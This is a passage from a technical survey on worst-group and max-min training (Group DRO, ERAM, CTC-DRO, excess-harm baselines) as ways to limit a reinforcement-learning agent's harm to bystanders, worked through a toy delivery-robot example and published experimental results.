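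On a modified CivilComments test, Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%, no better than the 36.8% from ordinary training. The new method reached up to 59.5%, but its average accuracy was 78.5%, about 9 points below Group DRO's. Group weights can correct for how common each group is, but not for examples missing from the training data.

A lower group loss also doesn't guarantee better performance. *STaR-DRO* (2026) reports that standard group reweighting reduced a language model's average group loss compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but lowered two F1 scores by 2.1 and 1.4 points. An F1 score combines the share of correct labels the model found with the share of its labels that were correct. A modified weighting rule raised both F1 scores by 1.1 points.

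### Which lessons carry over to an agent

The memorization problem is less likely to affect an agent that gathers its own data. Every delivery the robot makes harms someone, so no policy brings both harms to zero, and the weights still matter however long it trains. The robot also collects new episodes each time its policy changes, rather than reusing the same 56 images. Strong regularization may therefore be unnecessary, unless the agent trains on a few simulated environments that it can memorize or on a fixed log of past behaviour.

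A robot can reduce its harm to A by staying away, but a classifier can't reduce its loss on waterbirds by looking at fewer of them. The harm h_A reflects this because it averages over all deliveries, including those that don't pass A. If the designer instead copied Group DRO literally and averaged the harm to A only over deliveries past A, and likewise for B, the averages would always be 3 for A and 1 for B. The algorithm would move nearly all the weight to A, but changing θ would not change either average.

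Group DRO can also sample a rare group at any time, while an agent has to encounter the bystander first. The robot meets bystander C on 1% of deliveries and harms C by 90 units each time, so the harm to C averages 0.9 per delivery. With η = 0.01, one encounter multiplies C's weight by about 2.5, and the weight gets no increase between encounters. A constant harm of 0.9 per delivery would raise the weight by the same factor over 100 deliveries, but in small steps. An agent with rare but serious encounters therefore needs a smaller η or larger batches to keep the bystanders' weights steady.

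The size of the smallest group limits accuracy in both supervised learning and policy learning. In Shen and colleagues' bound on worst-group loss, the statistical terms depend on the sizes of the smallest training group and the smallest validation group, so adding examples from common groups doesn't reduce them. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for policies learned from records of past decisions, and recommends collecting more data from small groups. For an agent, the designer would do this by making rare encounters more frequent in training, as with bystander C. If the designer can't do that, an agent that learns to avoid a bystander also collects less data about that bystander.

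The data an agent collects about each bystander also change as its policy changes, much as the blond men in the modified CelebA test acquired glasses. If the robot learned about C while driving slowly, its estimate of the harm to C may be wrong once it drives faster. Designers have begun to use worst-group training in reinforcement learning. For example, *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies it to prompts grouped by difficulty.

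The advice on choosing a model applies to agents almost unchanged, as long as harms to different bystanders are measured on comparable scales. A designer can save several policies during training, run each in separate evaluation episodes, and compare them by their highest average harm to any one bystander instead of by total reward. The evaluation must include enough encounters with every bystander, which for C means far more than 100 ordinary deliveries.

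## Does learning the weights on bystanders work in reinforcement learning?

Softmin weights depend only on current harms, while Group DRO weights build up throughout training. ERAM, which Byeon and colleagues published in 2025, trains a neural-network policy using a combination of the two. In simulated traffic, it did better than an algorithm that follows only the worst-off bystander. However, the proof that its final policy converges requires so much regularization that the weights stay almost equal.

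### The ERAM update

ERAM stands for Entropy-Regularized Adversary for Max-min MORL (multi-objective reinforcement learning). It adds an entropy bonus for each player in the game between a learner and an opponent. The learner's bonus is τ times the entropy of its policy, and the opponent's is τ_w times the entropy of the weights. Both players update once per batch.

The learner uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far one update can change the probability of an action. A critic network estimates a separate return for each bystander, and PPO trains on the weighted sum. The opponent's update is

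w_new = softmax( −((1 − β)/τ_w) · V + β log w_old ), with β = 1/(λτ_w + 1)

where V is the list of estimated returns and λ is the step size for the weights. Since each return is the negative of a harm, the new weight on bystander i is proportional to

( w_i · exp(λ h_i) )^β

The part in brackets is the exponential update from Group DRO. The power β, which is between 0 and 1, then pulls the weights back toward equality. Suppose two bystanders start with equal weights, one always suffers 0.2 more harm than the other, λ is 1 and τ_w is 0.1. The weight on the worse-off bystander rises to 54.5% after one update and eventually approaches 88%, the softmin value at that temperature. Without the power β, it would approach 100%.

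Removing one or both parts of the update gives three simpler methods:

| Setting | New weight on bystander i | Method |
|---|---|---|
| No memory (λ → ∞, β = 0) | proportional to exp(h_i/τ_w) | softmin at temperature τ_w |
| No entropy term (τ_w = 0, β = 1) | proportional to w_i · exp(λh_i) | exponential update |
| Neither | all the weight on the largest harm | GGF-PPO |

GGF-PPO is the PPO version of the Gini algorithm from Siddique and colleagues, with all the weight on the lowest return. After each batch, it finds the bystander with the largest estimated harm and runs a PPO update on that harm alone. All the weight can therefore move from one bystander to another after every batch.

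Over many updates, ERAM's weights are a softmax, at temperature τ_w, of a running average of each harm. The newest estimate counts for 1 − β of that average. Averaging reduces sampling noise, but the average lags behind the policy by 1/(λτ_w) updates.

For the delivery robot, the entropy term determines whether the swings die out. Suppose the robot takes plain gradient steps of size α and both players update at the same time. Near the balance point, the swings shrink if τ_w is greater than 3α and grow if it is smaller, whatever λ is. With α = 0.01, a τ_w of 0.05 is large enough for the swings to shrink, and the robot settles at a worst-case harm of 0.764 instead of 0.75. With α = 0.1, τ_w has to exceed 0.3, which raises the worst-case harm to at least 0.83.

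### ARAM's moving reference point

The entropy term in ERAM treats equal weights as the default. ARAM, the adaptively regularized version, replaces this default with a set of reference weights that it recalculates after every batch:

c_i proportional to exp( E[ r_i · r_j ] )

Here r_i is the reward for bystander i at one step, and j is the bystander who was worst off in the previous batch. ARAM adds (1 − β) log c to the expression inside ERAM's softmax. This gives more weight to bystanders who suffer in the same situations as the worst-off one, so the policy can improve outcomes for several of them together.

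Byeon and colleagues say c captures a correlation, but the formula averages the product of two rewards without adjusting for their means or scales. Multiplying every harm by 10 multiplies these products by 100 and can make the reference weights nearly one-hot.

The reference c can also jump between batches. No delivery harms both A and B, so the product of their harms is always zero. At θ = 0.25, c puts 0.90 of the weight on A if A was worst off in the last batch, but only 0.32 if B was. ARAM's memory softens these jumps, but no one has proved that ARAM converges.

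### Results at a simulated intersection

The main experiments used a simulated four-way intersection where the agent controls the traffic lights. Harm is the total waiting time on a road, or in a single lane. There were three settings:

- Base-4 has 10,000 vehicles and one harm for each of four roads, with most of the traffic running between north and south.
- Asym-4 has 4,000 vehicles, unequal traffic from opposite directions and different turning patterns on each road.
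- Asym-16 has the same traffic as Asym-4 but a separate harm for each of 16 lanes.

Training lasted 100,000 steps in the first two settings and 200,000 in the third. Byeon and colleagues ran each method five times, measured the largest average harm over 32 episodes for each trained policy, and averaged the five results:

| Method | Base-4 | Asym-4 | Asym-16 | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
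| ARAM | 1,160 | 2,696 | 15,043 | 120 / 87 / 365 |
| ERAM | 1,387 | 2,732 | 17,334 | 111 / 87 / 356 |
| Park and colleagues | 1,681 | 3,510 | 23,663 | 346 / 241 / 1,125 |
| GGF-PPO | 1,731 | 3,501 | 21,663 | 122 / 85 / 394 |
| GGF-DQN | 1,838 | 3,053 | 17,792 | – |
| Average objective (DQN) | 2,774 | 4,245 | 27,499 | – |

The comparison with GGF-PPO is the most informative about the weights, because both algorithms use PPO. ERAM's largest harm was 20% to 22% lower than GGF-PPO's in all three settings, and training took about as long. The comparison with the average objective is less informative because that baseline used deep Q-learning, so PPO itself may account for part of the difference.

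ERAM was also about three times as fast as Park and colleagues' method, and in Base-4 it had 13,704 parameters, compared with 274,084 for theirs.

The results have no error bars, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. In Asym-16, for example, ERAM was less than 3% better than GGF-DQN, which optimizes the easier per-episode surrogate. ERAM and ARAM also had an advantage in tuning. For each setting, Byeon and colleagues chose the best of 63 combinations of λ and β, two parameters that GGF-PPO doesn't have.

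The scores also depend on how they are averaged over training runs. Park and colleagues first averaged each road's result over the runs and then took the worst road. If one policy neglects the north road and another neglects the east, averaging first hides both problems. Calculated this way, their method scores 1,455 in Base-4 instead of 1,681, and ERAM's lead over it shrinks from 294 to 68.

ERAM's advantage over GGF-PPO was smaller in three other environments. In the task with two endangered species, both had a lowest return of 27 (higher is better). ERAM's lowest return was 25.1 and GGF-PPO's was 24.3 for a robot arm with four targets, and they were 1.56 and 1.47 in a Four-Room maze. ARAM scored highest in all three environments.

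### What the convergence theorem requires

Byeon and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for ERAM when the policy is stored in a table and the agent knows its values exactly. The errors in the policy, the weights and the values all shrink by at least a fixed factor per update. With γ = 0.9, the errors shrink tenfold in about 3,000 updates at the fastest rate the theorem covers. The weights have to change more slowly than the policy. A second theorem allows errors in the estimated values, but then training ends only near the solution.

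Both theorems need the entropy term on the weights to be large:

τ_w ≥ 12K · (r_max + τ log|A|)² / ( τ(1 − γ)⁴ )

K is the number of bystanders, |A| is the number of actions and r_max is the size of the largest reward. With two bystanders, two actions, harms between 0 and 1 per step, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, τ_w has to be at least 2.7 million. Each bystander's total discounted harm can't exceed 10, so the two totals differ by at most 10, and the final weights both lie between 0.499999 and 0.500001. Even with the most favourable τ, about 1.4, τ_w still has to be at least about 665,000.

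Other discount factors or reward scales don't solve the problem. The largest possible difference between two returns is 2r_max/(1 − γ). Dividing it by the smallest allowed τ_w shows that the logarithm of the ratio between any two final weights is at most

(1 − γ)³ / (24K log|A|)

Therefore, with at least two bystanders and two actions, no final weight can be more than about 3% larger than another. If training starts from equal weights, the same limit holds throughout training. Under the theorem's conditions, ERAM converges to a policy that nearly minimizes average harm. The delivery robot would send almost every delivery past B.

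The paper also states that the regularized solution is close to the true worst-case solution if τ and τ_w are small enough. That is correct, but a τ_w small enough to make this guarantee useful is far too small for the convergence theorem to apply.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so ERAM may converge with much less regularization. Byeon and colleagues note that an earlier proof for two-player games carries over if both players use matching step sizes and regularization. But that proof is for an optimistic algorithm, and ERAM is designed to update its weights more slowly than its policy.

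### What the experiments add to the theory

Byeon and colleagues generated 50 random problems in each of three sizes, all small enough to store as tables. The gap to equilibrium, which is the total the two players could gain if each changed its choices while the other's stayed fixed, fell quickly in all three sizes. They also compared ERAM with the method of Park and colleagues on three random problems with two states, two actions and two objectives. Over 3,000 steps, the older method kept oscillating, while ERAM settled near the best value.

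These runs used τ_w = 0.05, but the theorem would require a τ_w of about 30 billion for the smallest problems. With λ = 0.0001, β was 0.999995, so over 5,000 updates the entropy term reduced the effect of the earliest harms on the weights by only about 2.5%. ERAM was in effect running the exponential update, so the entropy term on the weights can hardly explain why it settled. The entropy bonus on the policy is a more likely cause, since it also damps swings when the weights change slowly.

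The traffic experiments used almost no policy bonus, with a coefficient of one millionth. ERAM's chosen τ_w values were roughly 2.5, 16 and 5 in the three settings. At 2.5, a difference of 10 in waiting time makes one settled weight 58 times another. Unless the code rescales rewards, ERAM's weights were probably much closer to one-hot than to equal.

An ablation suggests the same thing. ERAM was not very sensitive to its settings unless β was near 0. Its worst results in Base-4 had a largest harm of about 6,000, more than twice that of the average objective. Byeon and colleagues treat a β near 0 as a test of removing memory. But they held λ fixed, so lowering β to 0.01 also raised τ_w to between 330 and 99,000, which pushed the weights toward equality. The strong regularization that the theorem needs may be what made these runs fail.

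### Optimistic updates without extra regularization

An agent can also damp the swings without changing the objective. *Anchor-Changing Regularized Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* does this with optimistic mirror descent. Each round starts from an anchor, which is the current policy and weights, and has two steps:

1. The algorithm takes a trial step from the anchor, using the harms and weights from the previous trial.
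2. It measures the harms at the new trial point, returns to the anchor, and takes the real step using these newer harms and the trial weights.

Both steps use the exponential update for the weights. The policy step maximizes the weighted return minus a penalty for moving away from the anchor policy. A short inner loop solves this approximately with natural policy gradients, which measure the size of a parameter update by how much the action probabilities change.

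As with ReLOAD, each player's update accounts for the other's predicted next change. In the robot example with steps of 0.1, the distance from equilibrium eventually shrinks by about 11% per round, instead of growing by 7.7%.

The general guarantee covers only the average returns, and its error bound is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)⁵, a factor of 100,000 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. A discount factor near 1 only slows the convergence guaranteed here, but in ERAM's theorem it also changes which policy the algorithm converges to.

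The paper tested the max-min version on a random problem with 20 states, 10 actions, two objectives and a discount factor of 0.8. The baseline was a natural policy gradient that follows only the worse objective, and both methods had tuned step sizes. With exact gradients, the optimistic algorithm's error fell in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of rounds, and it fell faster than the baseline's. But each of its rounds contained 2 to 20 policy updates, compared with one for the baseline.

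When gradients were estimated from samples and every update was counted, the optimistic algorithm was still ahead for the first 200 updates, but both methods were close to the best value after about 250. The paper's neural-network experiments used other objectives, so they don't show how the max-min version performs with a large policy.

### Group weights for language-model prompts

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* learns weights on groups of mathematics prompts. It groups the prompts by how often the model has recently found a correct answer in eight attempts, with one group for success rates of 0 to 10%, another for 10 to 20%, and so on. Prompts move between groups as the model improves, but only after crossing a boundary by some margin, so that noise doesn't move them back and forth.

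For each group, the algorithm keeps a running average S of the training loss and multiplies the group's updates by exp(ηS), up to a cap. Apart from the cap and similar safeguards, these are the same kind of weights as ERAM's, with a temperature of 1/η. The algorithm averages the loss per prompt instead of summing it, so groups don't gain weight just for being large.

A separate method varies how many answers the model samples for each prompt, with an average of four, and doesn't change the weights. If v is the variance of the gradient estimate from one answer, the best number of answers is proportional to √v. For two equally common groups of prompts with variances of 1 and 9, this means 2 and 6 answers instead of 4 each, which reduces the average variance by 20%. A designer who controls the training environment could use the same rule to give more episodes to bystanders whose gradients are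 harder to estimate.

The paper trained three Qwen3 models on about 14,000 prompts and compared each method with ordinary GRPO. The table gives the share of benchmark questions with at least one correct answer in eight attempts, at the best checkpoint of each run:

| Model size | GRPO | Learned weights | Varied number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
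| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

These scores don't show accuracy on the worst group, which the paper measured only in a smaller study on the MATH benchmark. There it was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a more standard version of Group DRO and 39.6% with the running averages. The more standard version concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while the version with running averages spread it over about 24.

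Early in training, the weights in the main experiment leaned toward prompts with above-average success rates, which the paper calls the learnable frontier. They did not favour the prompts that the model failed most often. This fits Ramesh and colleagues' finding that a high GRPO loss doesn't reliably identify failing tasks. Shifting weight to prompts with a useful gradient may be a good way to raise accuracy, but the corresponding rule for bystanders could neglect someone whom the agent harms equally badly every time. The weights on bystanders therefore need to depend on measured harm.

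Groups based on success rates also differ from bystanders in that their membership changes. A prompt leaves the lowest group once the model starts to solve it, so that group always contains prompts with low success rates, whereas the harm to a given bystander can fall as the agent improves.

### Learned weights and side-effect penalties

These methods could handle a side-effect penalty with little change. The designer would give the agent one objective per bystander, with a reward at each step of

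r − κ · c_i

where r is the task reward, c_i is the harm to bystander i at that step, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The lowest return is then the task return minus κ times the worst-case harm term. Since the task return is the same in every objective, it cancels out of ERAM's weights. It would not cancel out of ARAM's reference weights, which depend on products of rewards.

None of the experiments with learned weights described here tests such a penalty with bystanders. In the intersection experiment, the agent's whole task is to reduce the drivers' waiting times, so it has no other reward to gain by harming them. The random problems have no bystanders, and the groups of prompts are not individuals with interests.

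The doll example from Alamdari and colleagues included other agents with their own returns, but it used fixed value functions and no learned weights. There is no combined test in these papers, though one may have been published elsewhere. Such a test would need a separate task reward and a PPO baseline trained on total harm, and it should report the largest harm for the final policy of each training run.

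## What happens when the worst-off bystander cannot be helped or is measured on another scale?

A worst-case harm term gives the agent a useful signal only if the agent can affect the largest harm. If one bystander is badly off whatever the agent does, the term stays constant while the others' harms rise or fall. If the designer records one bystander's harm in larger units than everyone else's, that bystander always looks worst off, and the agent ignores the rest.

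### A bystander who always suffers 2 units

Suppose that bystander C is no longer someone the delivery robot rarely meets, but a neighbour who suffers 2 units of harm per delivery from road traffic, whatever the robot does. The harms are now

h_A = 3θ, h_B = 1 − θ and h_C = 2

B's harm never reaches 2, and A's harm exceeds 2 only when θ is above 2/3. Below that point, the worst-case harm term is 2 and its gradient is zero. If a robot starts at θ = 0.5, training never changes θ. If it starts at θ = 1, θ stops near 2/3, where A suffers about 2 units of harm instead of the achievable 0.75. Both robots have met their objective, because every θ from 0 to 2/3 is optimal.

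The reward r_min from Alamdari and colleagues has the same weakness because it compares absolute returns. If one agent has the lowest weighted return in every terminal state and the trained agent can't change that return, the extra reward is the same wherever the trained agent stops.

The log-sum-exp relaxation never gives A and B a weight of exactly zero. C's term in its sum is constant, so adding C doesn't change which policy is best. It only shrinks the slopes:

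| Temperature (μ) | Weight on A and on B at θ = 0.25 | Best θ | Larger of A's and B's harms there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000004 each | 0.2225 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 each | 0.113 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.18 each | 0 | 1 |

At μ = 0.1, a robot with a step size of 0.1 needs about 160,000 updates to get from θ = 0 to θ = 0.2, compared with three without C. Sampling noise makes even this slow progress unlikely. At θ = 0.25, A and B together contribute a slope of about 0.000007. C's true slope is zero, but REINFORCE's estimate of it from 100 deliveries has a standard deviation of 0.46. Subtracting C's average harm from each observation removes this noise here, but only because C's harm never varies.

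Softening helps only if the temperature μ is about as large as the gap between C's harm and the others', which is 1.25 at θ = 0.25. But at μ = 1 the robot sends every delivery past B. In this example, μ = 0.5 is a reasonable compromise. If C suffered 10 units of harm, however, the same temperature would give A and B only about a hundred-millionth of the weight each.

### Speech recognition in several languages

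Because Group DRO's weights build up over time, a group with a permanently high loss, like C, eventually gets nearly all the weight. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that this happens in practice in *CTC-DRO*, where they trained models to transcribe six languages at once, with each language as a group. The models used the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which depends on the total probability of all the ways to align a transcript with a recording and is usually higher for longer recordings. Spanish had many long recordings, so Group DRO gave it a large weight even though it was among the best-transcribed languages. The languages' sounds and the recording conditions also caused differences in loss that no model could remove entirely. Dividing each loss by the length of the recording or transcript did not solve the problem.

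CTC-DRO makes two changes. It computes each language's loss on batches with about the same total length of audio, and it replaces the exponential weight update with

new w_g proportional to w_g · exp( η · ℓ_g / (w_g + α) )

where ℓ_g is the loss of group g, η is the step size and α is a smoothing constant. A group that already has a large weight gets a smaller increase. If the losses stay constant, the weights settle where w_g + α is proportional to ℓ_g for every group that still has weight. With a very large α, the rule becomes Group DRO again.

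With α = 0.1, the robot settles at θ ≈ 0.15, where the harm to B is 0.85, provided the weights adjust quickly. With α = 0.5, it settles at θ ≈ 0.24, close to the best value. With α = 1, C gets all the weight whenever θ is below 1/3, so the robot again has no signal to learn from. As α approaches zero, the weights become proportional to the harms, and the robot minimizes the sum of squared harms. The smoothed rule therefore no longer minimizes the largest harm, which is why the robot can still learn when that harm is fixed.

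Bartelds and colleagues tested two pretrained models, MMS and XLS-R, on five sets of languages, and repeated two of the sets with more training data. They measured the character error rate, the number of corrections a transcript needs per 100 characters, which can exceed 100. For the worst language, the rates in five of the 14 comparisons were:

| Languages and model | Ordinary training | Group DRO | CTC-DRO |
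|---|---|---|---|
| Set 3, XLS-R | 33.2 | 38.0 | 32.2 |
| Set 1, MMS | 60.8 | 86.6 | 56.8 |
| Set 5, MMS | 90.0 | 62.2 | 57.5 |
| Set 2 with more data, MMS | 66.9 | 105.4 | 48.1 |
| Set 2 with more data, XLS-R | 97.2 | 102.9 | 51.4 |

Group DRO had a higher error on the worst language than ordinary training in seven of the 14 comparisons, and a higher average error in all of them. CTC-DRO had the lowest error on the worst language in every comparison and the lowest average error in 13. Part of its lead may come from tuning, since its settings were chosen from six combinations and Group DRO's from two.

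On set 5 with MMS, removing CTC-DRO's length matching raised the worst language's error rate from 57.5 to 84.6, and removing its smoothing raised it to 102.1. With XLS-R on the same languages, Group DRO put nearly all its weight on one language for long periods, while CTC-DRO spread the weight more evenly and always kept Japanese, the worst-performing language, among the two most heavily weighted.

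The parallel with bystanders is incomplete. Bartelds and colleagues could check their losses against a separate measure of performance, but harm to a bystander is itself what the designer wants to reduce. The hardest languages in their study also improved with training, unlike C.

### Keeping everyone at a normal weight

*STaR-DRO* protects the other groups more directly. It tracks a running average of each group's loss and divides it by the average across the groups in the batch. An update then shifts weight toward the harder groups and can reduce a group's weight to exactly zero. For training, the algorithm converts these weights into multipliers between 1 and a ceiling, which was 10 to 30 in the experiments. Groups with more than an equal share of the weight get a multiplier above 1, and all others get 1, including any whose weight is zero.

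In the experiments, models labelled messages between patients and clinicians, with nine types of communication as the groups. STaR-DRO raised the F1 score for these types by 1.1 points and lowered the validation loss in 70 of 72 combinations of model and group. Without the bounded multipliers, it lowered the F1 score by 0.6 points.

In the robot example, C would eventually take all the weight. With a floor of 1 and a ceiling of 10, C's multiplier would instead be 10, and A and B would each keep a multiplier of 1, or a twelfth of the total, which is a strong enough signal to learn from. But A and B count equally, so the robot minimizes the sum of their harms and sends every delivery past B. The floor keeps the robot from ignoring A and B, but it doesn't protect whichever of them is worse off.

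### Subtracting a baseline

The more direct remedy is to change what the objective compares. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, describe a group whose data come from bad cameras. Its loss is always the highest, so worst-group training accepts large losses for everyone else in return for small gains on that group. They subtract a calibration term from each loss before taking the maximum. In terms of harm, the objective becomes

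max over i of (h_i − b_i)

where b_i is a baseline and h_i − b_i is the excess harm. One option is to set b_i to the lowest harm that any policy could achieve for bystander i alone. Passing only B spares A completely, and passing only A spares B, so both have a baseline of 0. C's baseline is 2. The excess harms are 3θ, 1 − θ and 0, which restores the original slopes and the solution at θ = 0.25.

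Studies of supervised learning support this approach. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) constructs a case with one noise-free group and one noisy group. The model with the smallest worst-group loss has an excess loss of 0.21 on one group, while another model keeps excess loss at or below 0.03 on both. In simulations, *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) found that minimizing worst-group loss (Group DRO) and minimizing worst-group excess loss agreed when groups were equally noisy. As the differences in noise grew, the Group DRO solution moved toward the noisier groups, while the excess-loss solution stayed where it was.

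Unequal baselines can come from unequal information as well as from noise. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) points out that two groups from the same population can have different lowest achievable losses just because one has results from more tests. An agent would face a similar difference if it had better sensors near one bystander than near another.

Using excess harm also changes whom the objective protects. Suppose B already suffers 0.4 units of harm that the robot didn't cause, so that B's total harm is 1.4 − θ. The ordinary worst-case term moves deliveries toward A to compensate B, until both suffer 1.05. The excess version ignores the existing harm and leaves A at 0.75 and B at 1.15. A designer who wants to limit the damage the robot does would prefer the excess version, but someone who cares about the welfare of the worst-off person would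 prefer the ordinary one. *Minimax Regret Optimization* also includes an example in which the uncalibrated objective arguably gives a better balance.

### Unavoidable harm, or harm compared with doing nothing

Research on side effects suggests two other baselines, the starting state and what would have happened had the agent done nothing. Which one restores the signal depends on where C's harm comes from:

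| Source of C's 2 units | Excess over the starting state | Excess over inaction | Excess over the lowest achievable harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic that was already there | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic that increases during the episode | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A charger the robot needs for any delivery | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Wherever the excess is 2, the robot again learns nothing about A and B. But in the last row, the robot is causing the harm to C. Subtracting that harm helps training but hides a reason not to use the robot at all.

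Baselines can also create bad incentives. Krakovna and colleagues describe a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a customer. An agent penalized for irreversible departures from the starting state takes the dish off the belt so that nobody can eat it. With an inaction baseline, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt collects its reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. This second problem arises when the penalty covers every change. Excess harm doesn't penalize a rescue, but an agent that has reduced someone's harm can later increase it up to the baseline without penalty. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their variant that compares returns with the starting state, where an agent may do just enough good to offset its damage.

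Comparing each action with doing nothing for only that step avoids the offsetting, but it can miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, both with and without its latest action. This requires a model of the environment or a way to learn these future effects.

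### Errors in the baseline

*Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2024) notes that the lowest achievable loss of each group is usually unknown. For bystanders, finding it means training a separate policy to spare each person. In *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023), Zhang, Bai and colleagues estimate these minimum losses and train the model on the excess above them. Errors in the estimates bias the gradients, but the paper proves that this bias stays under control when the losses are convex. Bartelds and colleagues considered excess loss the ideal measure for speech recognition, but chose smoothing because the irreducible part of the loss was too hard to estimate.

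A policy that hasn't fully learned to spare A does A more harm than necessary, so the designer overestimates the unavoidable harm. If the estimate is 0.4 instead of 0, the robot balances 3θ − 0.4 against 1 − θ and settles at θ = 0.35. A then suffers 1.05 units instead of 0.75. The error therefore harms whichever bystander the agent found hardest to spare. For groups with little data, Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, suggest adding data from other groups and choosing its weight based on results for the group of interest.

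If C's harm really is fixed, only an underestimate of C's baseline can do damage. An estimate of 1.25 or more still lets the robot find θ = 0.25, because C's excess harm is then at most 0.75. With an estimate of 1, the objective is flat from θ = 0 to θ = 1/3. But if the robot could reduce C's harm from 2 to 0.5 with a quieter motor, a baseline of 2 would remove any reason to do so.

A designer who can choose the baselines freely can justify almost any policy. Słowik and Bottou prove that a local minimum of any fixed weighted sum is also a local minimum of a calibrated worst-case objective, if each baseline equals that group's loss at the solution. Baselines of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C make θ = 0 optimal, so minimizing total harm would appear to protect the worst-off bystander. They conclude that choosing the baselines amounts to deciding which outcomes are acceptable. They also advise checking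 each group's lowest achievable loss first. If one of these is unacceptable, the designer needs better data or a different model, because worst-group training can't reduce it further.

### Bystanders without a common unit

Subtracting a baseline corrects for different starting points but not for different units. If the designer records A's harm in units a tenth as large, the figure becomes 30θ, and the robot settles at θ = 0.03. B then suffers 0.97 units of harm, although nothing about the deliveries has changed.

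Dividing each excess harm by its largest possible value treats those largest harms as equally bad. A's harm ranges from 0 to 3 and B's from 0 to 1, so the rescaled harms are θ and 1 − θ. The robot now splits its deliveries evenly, and A suffers 1.5 units, twice as much as without rescaling. This would be right if a unit of A's harm mattered a third as much as a unit of B's. If both harms were hours of lost sleep, the rescaling would penalize A for being more vulnerable. The designer has to decide how the harms compare before taking a maximum, because training data can't determine this.

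### Turning to the next-worst bystander

The maximum excess harm can still be fixed when no single policy can spare everyone. Suppose the robot must also do 4 units of harm per delivery to either D or E. It could spare either one, so both baselines are 0, but it can't spare both. The best it can do is split the harm evenly, for an expected harm of 2 each, so the objective again provides no training signal about harm to A and B.

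*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in reinforcement learning. There, an opponent selects the training environments where the agent's return is furthest below the best possible, a gap called regret. Selecting by regret avoids the impossible environments that selecting by lowest return tends to produce. But in some mazes the agent couldn't see which of two branches held the goal, so it could only guess, and its regret stayed at 1. Ordinary mazes had a regret of at most 0.9, so the opponent almost never chose them, and the agent did poorly on them.

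Beukman and colleagues' algorithm, ReMiDi, first minimizes the largest regret. It then fixes the agent's behaviour in the situations that the highest-regret environments can produce, and trains on the environments with the next-highest regret. They compared it with a method that minimizes only the largest regret. In a game with 64 levers, agents trained with either method could only guess when the correct lever was hidden. When the game revealed the correct lever, the ReMiDi agent always chose it, while the other agent failed. On a simulated walking task, ReMiDi scored 344 and the other method scored 126. Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to include unavoidable regret, which they say had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. ReMiDi also has to know which situations each environment can produce.

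For the robot with A, B and C, the corresponding rule leaves C's harm at 2 and minimizes the larger of the other two harms, which gives θ = 0.25 without a baseline. But the rule is discontinuous. If C's harm were 2 − 0.001θ, reducing it would take priority, and the robot would raise θ to nearly 2/3. This would increase A's harm from 0.75 to about 2 and reduce C's by 0.0004. If C's harm were 2 + 0.001θ, the robot would choose θ = 0, and B's harm would be 1.

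No realistic batch of episodes can distinguish these three cases. The designer could treat C as finished once the possible improvement falls below some tolerance, but then all the weight jumps away from C when a noisy estimate crosses that tolerance. Using excess harm avoids the jump in this example. C's excess is never more than 0.001, so the solution stays at θ = 0.25 in all three cases.
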